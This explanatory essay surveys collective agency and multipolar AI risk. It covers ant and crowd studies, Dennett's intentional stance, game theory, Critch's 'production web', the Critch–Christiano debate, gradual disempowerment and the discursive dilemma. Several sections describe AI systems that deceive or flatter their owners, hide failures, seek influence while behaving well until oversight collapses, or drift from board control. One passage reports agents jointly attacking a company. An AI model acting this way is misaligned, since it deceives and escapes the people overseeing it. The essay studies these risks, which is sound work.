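# When many AI systems and institutions act as one: collective agency and multipolar AI risk

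## What is a collective agent, and what is a multipolar AI scenario?

A collective agent is a group that acts enough like a single agent that outsiders can usefully treat it as one, even if its goals differ from those of its members. A multipolar AI scenario is a future in which many AI systems, firms and states hold power and none of them dominates the rest. The first idea comes mostly from philosophy and economics, the second from research on catastrophic risks from AI. They are related because a world full of AI systems could go badly without any single system going rogue, and a large group of such systems might come to behave as if it had aims of its own that nobody gave it. Together they raise the questions of how the dangers change when many systems act jointly, and when people should treat the joint system as one agent.

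The second question is easier to see in ordinary groups, which people talk about as if they wanted things. They say a crowd leaving a stadium wants to get out, a stock market wants a rate cut, a firm wants a bigger share of sales, and an ant colony wants a new nest. Does talking this way help anyone predict what the group will do next?

Attributing a goal to a crowd leaving a stadium adds little to predictions of how it will move. Each person's wish to reach the exit helps a lot with prediction, but that wish belongs to the person. *Emergent Structural Mechanisms for High-Density Collective Motion Inspired by Human Crowds* (2016) models a packed crowd as bodies that push on one another while each heads for the same spot. The model leaves out social interaction and has no term for a goal held by the crowd. At very high densities people sway back and forth together, which *Exploring Dense Crowd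 Dynamics* (2025) attributes to physical contact and lack of room. Assuming that the crowd wants to get out can even lead to the wrong prediction. A single agent with ten thousand bodies and a wish to empty the stadium would keep the far rows in their seats until the people near the doors had gone, whereas real crowds press forward.

Markets look similar, since prices result from many traders who each pursue their own ends. Firms are harder to classify. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) argued that treating a firm as an individual is as much a mistake as treating the wheat market as one, though people seldom make the mistake with the wheat market. On their account, a firm is a legal fiction that connects contracts among owners, managers, workers, lenders and customers, and its behaviour results from the balance reached between their conflicting aims.

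Jensen and Meckling's argument concerns what a firm is made of, and a web of contracts could still be easy to predict as a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives "company C is pursuing a new strategy" as an example of a statement that is only approximately true but still helps with prediction. A more specific result from Jensen and Meckling does weaken the one-agent view. They show that a manager who owns only part of a firm will run it in a way that makes it worth less than a sole owner would, which anyone who assumes that the firm maximises its own value will get wrong. Someone who assumes that a firm wants profit may therefore predict its prices well but the size of its head office badly.

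Colonies of the ant *Temnothorax albipennis* move when their nest is destroyed, and they prefer dark nests to bright ones. In *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014) put a radio tag on every worker in six colonies, broke open the old nest and offered each colony one dark nest and one bright one. In one condition, automatic doors kept any ant that had entered one new nest from entering the other, so no ant could compare them. Four colonies still moved into the dark nest, and two split between the two nests. When the doors let every ant into both nests, three colonies chose the dark nest and three split. The median time to a decision was 38 minutes in both conditions.

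Six colonies is a small sample. Even with free access, only 13 of the 115 active ants visited both nests, so the doors prevented fewer comparisons than one might expect. But that helps the point, since hardly any ant compares the nests and yet no colony settled outright on the bright one. Saying that the colony wants a dark nest roughly predicts where it ends up, and nobody could have learned this by watching one ant compare her options.

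### Dennett's three stances

The test in these examples is whether saying that a system wants something helps predict what it will do. This test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) distinguished three ways a person might predict a chess-playing computer's next move.

Taking the physical stance means predicting what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature, by tracing the electricity through its circuits. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. Taking the design stance means ignoring the physics and assuming that the machine will do what its program is for. Most people predict an alarm clock this way, without knowing or caring whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The method fails when the clock breaks, leaving only the physical stance. Taking the intentional stance means treating the machine as a rational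 agent. One works out what goals it ought to have and what information it ought to have given its situation, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those goals in light of that information. This is the only method a human opponent can use against a good chess computer.

An agent can be defined as a system whose behaviour people can predict well by supposing that it has goals and chooses actions that serve them. This definition does not require the system to be conscious or made of any particular material, so it can apply to a group.

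Describing something as having beliefs and desires doesn't make it an agent if the description adds no predictive power. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. Many claims about groups fail in the same way. If someone says share prices fell because the market "wanted" to correct itself, but could not have said so the day before, attributing that desire to the market adds no predictive power either.

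Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. This answers the opposite worry, that agency is a matter of opinion and observers only rely on it because they can't do the physics. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything on Wall Street particle by particle, including the finger movements of a broker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss that countless other finger movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone looks for it.

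The doors in the ant experiment come close to such a test. The experimenters changed which ants knew what, and the colonies chose about as well as before. Robinson and colleagues also explain the choice at the level of the single ant, who accepts a nest and recruits others if it meets her own standard, and otherwise keeps searching. This explanation is compatible with the claim about what the colony wants. We can take the design stance towards the ant or the intentional stance towards the colony, depending on the question.

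The intentional stance sometimes works at two levels at once, as it does for a firm and the people in it. The larger agent is then called a superagent, and the agents that make it up are its subagents. Some researchers want a general theory of this nesting, which they call hierarchical agency. A superagent's subagents can disagree a good deal, and a group of agents can be quite orderly without being a superagent.

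### Collective intelligence and collective agency

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems. Collective agency depends on whether the group has goals, so the ants' cleverness does not by itself make them a collective agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, illustrates the difference with termites. A colony can build a mound and a single termite cannot, so mound-building is an emergent capability. The colony also has an emergent goal, because "it is trying to build a mound" is a good guide to the colony's behavior but a poor guide to any one termite's. Termite colonies have both properties, which makes the two easy to confuse.

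A group can be intelligent without being an agent. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* divides methods of collective problem-solving by whether members exchange information. Procedures that exploit the "wisdom of crowds" can work without any exchange. Suppose three strangers guess the number of beans in a jar that holds 1,000. They guess 700, 900 and 1,400. These guesses are off by 300, 100 and 400, but the errors happen to cancel, so the average is exactly right. The group outperforms each of its members, but it is not trying to do anything, and there is no sensible way to predict its next move.

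In the reverse case, a group has a joint goal but is no more intelligent than its members. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, had ants and people steer an awkwardly shaped load through a tight space, alone and in groups. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that groups of ants did much better than single ants. Groups of people did about as well as their average member when they could talk freely, and worse than people working alone when the experimenters restricted their communication to something like the ants'. The researchers' explanation is that people went along with the consensus, so the group tried the most obvious moves first. Every group had a clear goal, and knowing that goal would have predicted much of what the group did.

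The distinction between collective abilities and collective goals matters for AI because each brings its own danger. Hammond and colleagues describe narrow systems for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals, which together could design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. A person with a harmful goal could use them this way even if the systems had no collective goal. Hammond and colleagues also describe a hypothetical social network whose moderation bots together shift users' politics, although each bot is programmed only to increase engagement or filter content. The worry in this case is that the group has a goal that no single bot has. In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. A possible case has since appeared: in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves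 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### One dominant system or many

A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and under which conditions. In the most familiar threat model in AI safety, a single very capable system acquires goals that its makers did not intend, hides them, gathers resources and takes control. Much AI safety work therefore examines one system at a time. Hammond and colleagues give several reasons why this is not enough. Two AI agents may serve their owners faithfully and still come into conflict because their owners' interests conflict. Errors that would be tolerable in one system can compound as they pass through a network. A group can also have combined abilities or goals that testing each member separately would never reveal.

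The one-culprit story usually leads to a unipolar outcome, in which a single actor shapes the future. Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave the extreme version a name. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, ask how likely such an outcome is if several AI systems are each seeking power. In their simplest model the first system attacks the others as soon as it can, and it ends up alone if

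attack time < lag time + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second system trails the first. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the second system is 15 days behind and a defence takes 3 days, then the defence is ready on day 18 and the world stays multipolar.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that a multipolar world would be safer than a unipolar one. If each new superintelligence has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned, meaning its values fit with humanity's, then a unipolar world has a one-in-ten chance of going well. In a world with a thousand superintelligences, about a hundred would be aligned, and humans might survive as partners in a coalition. They grant that the argument weakens if the superintelligences keep fighting one another, since humans could die in the crossfire.

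Another weakness of the argument is that it needs a thousand independent draws, but AI systems are easy to copy. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. If the thousand systems are copies of one model, there is something like a one-in-ten chance that all of them are aligned and a nine-in-ten chance that none is, which is the same gamble as in the unipolar case.

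The London policy institute Chatham House argues that trends in 2025 and early 2026, including a boom in defence technology, could lead to an AI industry that one or two actors would find hard to dominate. But counting companies or computers does not show how many agents there are, and a world that looks multipolar by that count can still have a single agent. Bostrom's singleton may contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a democratic state does. It could even form without a conqueror or a government, if all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to hold the same basic values.

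### Nash equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory provides the standard way to predict a group without treating it as one agent. Each player has a set of strategies and a payoff that depends on what everyone does. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given the strategies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else. In symbols, for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *s*ᵢ,

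*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ\*, *s*₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ\*),

where *u*ᵢ is the player's payoff, the asterisks mark the equilibrium strategies and *s*₋ᵢ\* stands for those of all the other players. Nobody can gain by changing course alone. A game may have several equilibria (everyone drives on the left, or everyone drives on the right), and nothing in the definition guarantees that an equilibrium is good for anybody.

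The prisoner's dilemma is the classic bad case. Suppose two firms are each about to release an AI system. Each can cooperate by testing its system thoroughly before release, or defect by releasing it early. The payoffs are invented numbers. Each cell lists firm A's payoff first, then firm B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

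If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting either way, and so does B. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Neither firm is malicious or confused, and replacing one firm's manager with a more sensible person would not help.

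If we apply the intentional stance to the pair, treating the two firms as one agent that wants the largest total payoff, we would predict that both cooperate, for a total of 6. But both defect, for a total of 2, so the two firms are not a superagent with that goal. One could say the pair has some other goal, such as mutual defection, but that only redescribes what the firms do, like saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is.

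Selfish firms can also have reason to cooperate if the game repeats. Suppose that after each round the firms meet again with probability δ, and that each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Steady cooperation gives each firm an expected total of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A firm that defects gets 5 once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more. An observer who only sees the firms cooperate therefore can't tell whether they are two selfish firms that expect to keep meeting or one agent with a joint goal. To find out, the observer has to see how they act under different conditions. If the firms learn that this round is their last, both have reason to defect, whereas a superagent that wanted the largest total payoff would keep cooperating.

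## How could many AI systems and institutions cause a catastrophe that none of them intends?

In a prisoner's dilemma between two AI firms, each releases a system too early, although both would prefer that neither had. Some researchers think the same problem among thousands of firms over decades could end with people losing control of the economy or even dying out. Nobody in these accounts wants that outcome, and removing any one firm or AI system would not prevent it.

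### The production web

The best-known account is Andrew Critch's "production web", from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software that helps managers by analysing a company's cash flows, workflows and internal messages. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that let it do this outpace those that don't, so management jobs, sometimes including the chief executive's, disappear in nearly every industry.

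The most automated firms also negotiate fastest, and they increasingly do business with one another. Mines, builders, utilities and robot-run factories form a network that can operate without outside firms. One firm extends the management software to engineering, including work on the software itself, and within a few years most of the network's human workers have left with generous payouts. Each firm now roughly maximises production in its own industry. This goal is left over from the early days, when developers trained the software on whatever business practices were most productive, and nobody deliberately chose it.

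At this stage people have little to complain about, because goods are cheap and plentiful. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without records to follow. Competition law doesn't help because it is based on harm to consumers, who aren't worse off. Even board members can't tell whether their firms are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

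Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep the firms' business, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose most of their influence. In the fastest version, automated trading organisations have deals with almost every major company by day 150.

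### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch calls what these stories have in common a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), a social process that continues no matter which agents carry out its parts. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people lead at different points. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Wherever a slow human step remains, whether in management, engineering or banking, some firm can gain by automating it.

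Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, calls a process "agent-agnostic" when roles like producer and consumer explain its important decisions better than facts about particular agents do. Someone predicting where a market is heading would therefore look at whether it has monopolies, whether firms have captured their regulators and whether there are unions, before asking what any one firm plans to do. Gilbert thinks some form of market failure is the most likely route to a multipolar disaster and may call for new antitrust action against AI firms.

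Calling a process "agent-agnostic" implies that replacing its agents wouldn't change the outcome. Suppose a person who cares deeply about human survival takes over one of the automated firms. If that is right, the firm either keeps pace with its rivals or loses its place to one that does, and the economy ends up where it was going anyway. Critch points out that it can be easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to talk one member out of it. He suggests that easing competition for every company may likewise be easier than holding back one, though he also wants people to work on the individual systems.

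He gives war as another example. Two countries each build a system that detects attacks, and each promises to answer any attack with total destruction. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. The result is the same whether software launches the missiles or officers launch them because they trust the software's report. Better sensors and less distrust between the countries would each make this less likely.

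These stories make the idea clear, but they can't show that any real process is robust, because Critch wrote every version and gave them all the same ending. A reviewer commenting beneath his article also objects that nearly all the scenarios assume a large part of the economy will always make the most efficient change available. Big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can rebel.

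### Would aligned AI prevent it?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in the comments. Suppose the AI running each firm is aligned with the firm's owners, meaning that it tries to do what they want. Competition would still push the firm to automate, trade with other automated firms and invest heavily, but the firm would be doing this for its shareholders, who want to survive. Competition explains why firms produce a lot, but not how they use the proceeds. If oxygen were running short, an aligned firm would work as hard to secure it as it had worked on its factories, and an aligned chief executive would have warned the board long before then. Christiano concluded that the story requires AI systems that fail their owners, as well as competition.

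Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that competition reduces it. At first the automated chief executive meets regularly with the board so that the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The system may warn the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead because rival boards are doing the same. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but none can risk being the only one that does. Critch also warned against rounding "very nearly aligned" up to "aligned", since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That arithmetic applies only if errors build up uncorrected, which is why the meetings matter so much to his argument.

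Christiano replied that a system that keeps its board happy day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. The two disagreed partly about what "aligned" means. Critch called this system highly aligned because it follows the board's instruction to go faster, while Christiano called it misaligned because the shareholders can't get their resources back.

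They also disagreed about how much of a disadvantage it is for a firm to keep its AI systems answerable to their owners. If the disadvantage is tiny, firms have little to gain by giving up control, and the best remedy is research on making AI do what its owners want. If keeping control slows firms down a lot, boards will keep giving it up until they find a way to stop together. Christiano thought the disadvantage would be tiny unless alignment itself turned out to be hard, while Critch thought it would be substantial in the early years. Critch also expected big companies to pay for alignment research out of self-interest, so he urged new researchers to work on how AI-run firms and states could strike bargains.

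Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that bargaining would be so hard. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together make up about two-fifths of the world economy and an even larger share of the AI industry. Their governments have avoided nuclear war, and they regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. Shulman expected these governments' leaders to act if honest AI advisers told them that they and everyone else were about to die. Critch replied in 2021 with personal estimates that were not based on a model. He put at least a 10% chance on human extinction this century through a race to the bottom between two or more cultures, and at most about 3% on a takeover by a single power.

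Another comment described a war that could start without any drift. In this scenario, military AI systems sincerely try to serve their governments but are worse at strategy than everybody believes, and they persuade leaders to make hair-trigger threats. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems that incompetent. The commenter answered that governments have relied on overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders can make that mistake again, good intentions in every AI system would not be enough to prevent such a war.

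Rohin Shah, who summarised the debate for a newsletter on alignment research, thought that fixing either failure would make the production web implausible. Critch agreed. The remaining dispute was over which failure would be easier to fix.

### What safeguards cost

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the cost. Suppose half of an economy belongs to firms that grow by 10% a year. The other half belongs to careful firms that pay for safeguards, such as audits and regular meetings with a human board, and grow by 7%. After *t* years the careful firms' share of the economy is

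1.07ᵗ / (1.07ᵗ + 1.10ᵗ).

The table also shows what happens if the safeguards are cheap, so that the careful firms grow by 9.9%, and what happens if a rule makes every firm pay for the expensive safeguards.

| Years | Careful firms grow 7%, others 10% | Careful firms grow 9.9%, others 10% | A rule holds all firms to 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| 50 | 20% | 49% | 50% |
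| 100 | 6% | 48% | 50% |

With expensive safeguards, the careful firms' share of the economy falls to 20% after 50 years and 6% after 100. This happens without anyone attacking them, because they grow 29-fold in the first 50 years while their rivals grow 117-fold. With cheap safeguards, their share hardly falls in a century, which is the kind of world Christiano had in mind. He imagined someone who saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99%, and estimated that this person's share would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows in proportion to savings, the loss is nearer a third, which strengthens his case. He added that taxes usually move more wealth than this from high savers to low savers.

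A rule that binds every firm keeps the careful firms' share of the economy at half, however expensive the safeguards are, but total output after 50 years is about 40% of what it would have been without the rule. The rule also has to be enforced, since any firm that secretly ignores it can grow at 10% a year. If it covers only one of two equal countries, the strict country's share of their joint economy falls to 20% in 50 years, much as in the version of the production web where strict countries stop mattering.

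The calculation assumes that the gap in growth lasts for a century and that safeguards bring the firm no benefit. If firms without safeguards have accidents that lower their annual growth by three percentage points, the gap disappears and no rule is necessary.

### Christiano's own account of failure

Christiano had already published a story in which no single system takes over. *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. Reported crime, for example, is much easier to measure than actual crime. AI makes people better at reaching the measurable goals, so the measures diverge from the things they stand for. Automated law enforcement told to reduce complaints and make people feel safe hides its failures and suppresses complaints. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking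 that their money is having an effect.

For a while people notice these problems and improve the measures. Eventually that work becomes too complex for human reasoning, and people have to hand it to systems that also pursue something measurable. States that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong.

Christiano adds a more sudden danger. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. Where it does, they behave well for as long as that helps them gain influence. Then a war or a serious cyberattack causes many automated systems to fail at once, people can't recover, and the influence-seeking systems no longer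 have any reason to behave well.

The early years of Christiano's story and Critch's would look much the same to people living through them, with rising wealth and honest disagreement about whether anything was wrong, but the causes differ. Christiano presents his story as what happens if people fail to make AI systems do what their users intend, so solving that problem would prevent it. In Critch's story, the firms' owners gradually give up control under pressure, even if they know how to keep it.

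In both stories, it eventually becomes too late to reverse the change. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. By then, nearly everybody doing anything in the world, including the AI systems, would oppose undoing the change, and together they could prevent its reversal.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this kind of argument from firms to society as a whole. Its premise is that institutions have served people's interests partly because they needed people. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people, even if nobody intends to exclude them.

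In the economy, people lose their wages first and then their say in what firms do. In culture, AI systems produce a growing share of what people read and watch, and ideas that no person came up with can spread. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer needs. Each loss makes the others worse. Citizens with no economic leverage struggle to win laws that protect their place in the economy, and a state with great influence over culture can make it harder for them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

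Oil states give some idea of what this might look like. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state funded by AI with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil instead of from their citizens' labour. Its claim that most people in these countries live in abject poverty is untrue of Saudi Arabia. But Saudis have little say in how their country is run, which fits the theory better than poverty would. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could stay numerous and prosperous while losing any real influence over where civilisation is heading. It counts this as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic way of getting their influence back, so depending on AI does not qualify by itself.

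The token-tax paper proposes taxing the units of text that AI models process, and passing the law before governments lose their incentive to do so. All AI firms in a country would pay, so none would lose ground to a domestic rival. But the revenue would come from AI, and the paper itself argues that this kind of income makes a state stop caring about its citizens. The tax would protect citizens only if they also secured a lasting claim on the money while they still had some leverage.

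### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The fullest critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), accepts that people will stop earning wages but denies that this leaves them powerless. It argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. People with money can still choose which culture to pay for. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and act on the answer. The paper offers a guess that the disempowerment of all humans, with AI alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

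According to the critique, the same forces could leave a small group of owners with nearly all the power, which would still disempower everyone else, but the owners would keep control.

Defenders of the gradual-disempowerment argument reply that the owners have less control than it seems, because prime ministers and chief executives already spend much of their time serving the needs of the institutions they lead. One defender imagines a contest between two teams, each made up of humans and AI systems. The first team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The second gives the same instruction but adds that its humans must stay in charge. The defender expects the first team to win and its humans to lose power.

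That example conflates giving up control over decisions with giving up profits. Competition rewards an owner who lets AI make decisions without asking, but it is less clear why it would reward an owner who gives away the profits. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a person could let AI systems earn as much as possible with no oversight and still own the result. The argument then depends on whether people can go on owning something they no longer understand. The investors in Christiano's story legally own their shares but don't benefit from them. However, their advisers are deceiving them, so that story again involves misaligned AI.

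In the version of the threat that the same critique presents as most convincing, about 20 companies build leading AI systems and hundreds more adapt them for sale. The systems don't seek power, but they are slightly misaligned, and people who use them get ahead. Users come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify this preference. A careful minority keeps some control for a while by investing its money, but it has to use misaligned AI to do so. Careful people also start fewer AI companies, so their influence shrinks. Their situation resembles that of the careful firms in the growth example, except that here people also stop wanting the safeguards.

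Another objection, raised by a commenter in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is that corrigible AI would solve the problem. A corrigible system lets the people responsible for it correct it, change it or shut it down. If all AI systems were corrigible, people could notice the drift and reverse it. But someone has to give the order, and corrigibility doesn't give any one firm a reason to do so. A board that fears its rivals may not want to.

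Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a sociological objection to the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, in which every feedback loop makes things worse. Jedlička argues that real societies also push back. People form movements, interpret what is happening to them and sometimes resist a technology they feel is being forced on them. The expectation of very powerful AI could also set off major conflict before the AI arrives. This is a good reason to doubt a steady decline into powerlessness. It is a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, because Jedlička's argument allows for sudden breaks as well as reversals, and Kulveit and colleagues give a reason why resistance might get harder.

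*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts in culture, because culture gives people the values they bring to politics and the economy. In its account, distorted values lead to bad politics, then to bad regulation, then to faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. As evidence that this is already happening, the paper says that recommendation algorithms on social media have shifted elections, but it cites a single work, from 2014, which is thin support for so large a claim.

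*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment on a much smaller scale, in people's everyday use of language models. Someone working with an AI system may produce work that expresses different values from the work they would have done alone. If such pairs also outperform people working alone, competition will spread them, and more of the work that matters to the economy and culture will drift away from human values. This harm requires both the difference in values and the better performance.

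### A taxonomy of multi-agent failures

These scenarios overlap, and it helps to separate how a group can fail from what makes failure likely. Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents want and what people want from them. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to cooperate. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion happens when agents cooperate where people need them to compete, as when pricing systems in a market together keep prices high.

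The remedy depends on the type of failure. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that engineers can reduce miscoordination with shared standards and better error handling, because it serves none of the agents' goals. Conflict and collusion can be the best available choice for each agent, so they tend to persist despite technical fixes and even safety training, and preventing them requires changing the agents' incentives.

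The boards in the production web are in conflict, since each wants its own firm to survive and they can't agree to slow down. Critch also suggested something closer to collusion, in which the production-maximising parts of rival firms or countries cooperate so well that they overwhelm the people they work for. Christiano asked for a concrete case, and argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them, so competition should weed out this kind of cooperation. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained. But that would be an ordinary bargain, and it doesn't explain why the monopolies' owners would lose out.

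Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, each of which can contribute to more than one type of failure. The examples in the table come mostly from scenarios by Critch, Christiano, and Kulveit and colleagues.

| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | Board members can't tell whether their firm still serves people |
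| Network effects | A small change in a network alters the behaviour of the whole | A few automated systems fail and set off failures in many others |
| Selection pressures | Training, or the choices of users and developers, favours harmful behaviour | Firms that keep human managers lose business |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another in dangerous feedback loops | Lost wages weaken citizens' political power, which costs them economic protection |
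| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others believe, or make threats they can't take back | Boards can't agree to slow down, and two countries promise automatic retaliation |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that its members lack | A network of firms pursues a goal that none of the firms has |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new ways to attack and new weaknesses | Many AI agents attack one company together |

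Emergent agency is the only factor on the list that involves a group with goals of its own, and both the production web and gradual disempowerment can happen without it. Critch advises readers not to think of a RAAP as an agent, because he expects this to confuse more than it helps. In his sketch of how someone might do so anyway, the process would have to cut across the boundaries of the agents that carry it out and keep working when somebody interferes with one of them. The group walking to the restaurant meets both conditions, which suggests that they are too easy to meet.

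## When do philosophers count a group as an agent?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require more of a group agent than acting together. Walking to a restaurant together takes very little organisation, and if that were enough, group agents would be everywhere. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) says an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs. For example, List believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it.

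A housing cooperative can do the same with paperwork. Its minutes record that the roof leaks, its charter commits it to keeping the building dry, and its treasurer can sign a contract with a roofer. The cooperative can believe that the roof leaks even if half its members never noticed. Pedestrians on a street have nothing like this. List also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, because he thinks the individuals are still the agents in those cases, even if they share an intention. A market is a little closer, since prices carry information about how things are, but nothing in a market encodes goals of its own.

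List's test differs slightly from Dennett's. For Dennett, a system is an agent if people can predict it well by taking the intentional stance, and there is nothing more to find out. List treats successful prediction only as evidence that the system meets the three conditions. Suppose a firm looked purposeful from outside, but investigators found no plans, records or procedures that could store a purpose. This would give List, but not Dennett, a reason to doubt that the firm was an agent.

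List argues that some group agents are real, not just metaphorical, because the social sciences can't make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents with goals. If a theory can't do without a property, that is a provisional reason to believe in the property, just as physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because their explanations require them. The weak point is the claim that social science can't do without group agents. Jensen and Meckling's work on managers who own only part of a firm explains some of the firm's behaviour better than the assumption that it maximises its own value, so List's argument has to succeed case by case.

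### The discursive dilemma

A group with beliefs needs some way of forming them, and voting, the obvious way, can go wrong. List and Pettit (2002) show why in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, using an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. By law, they must hold the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q).

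| | p: valid contract | q: defendant broke it | p and q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent. But if the court decides every question by majority vote, it finds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. This happens because different pairs of judges make up the majorities for p and for q, and only judge 1 belongs to both. Here the court can't both follow the majority of its members on every question and be consistent. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma.

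Groups can run into this problem without ever voting on everything at once. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier decisions bear on this one, whatever its members would prefer.

Changing the voting rule won't solve the problem. List and Pettit assume that each member's judgments are complete (the member accepts every proposition under discussion or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member also accepts any proposition under discussion that follows from those judgments). They then prove that no procedure for combining the members' judgments can guarantee the same for the group's judgments while meeting three conditions:

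- **Universal domain.** The procedure works for every combination of judgments that such members could hold.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which members hold a judgment, only how many.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what the members think about that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem covers any group of two or more that has to judge at least p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q". For a group of three, the table provides nearly all of the proof. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept that p and q are not both true. Because these three propositions have equal support, anonymity and systematicity require the court to accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", because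 it has rejected the negation. But "p and q" implies p, which the court has also rejected. The argument holds however large a majority the court requires.

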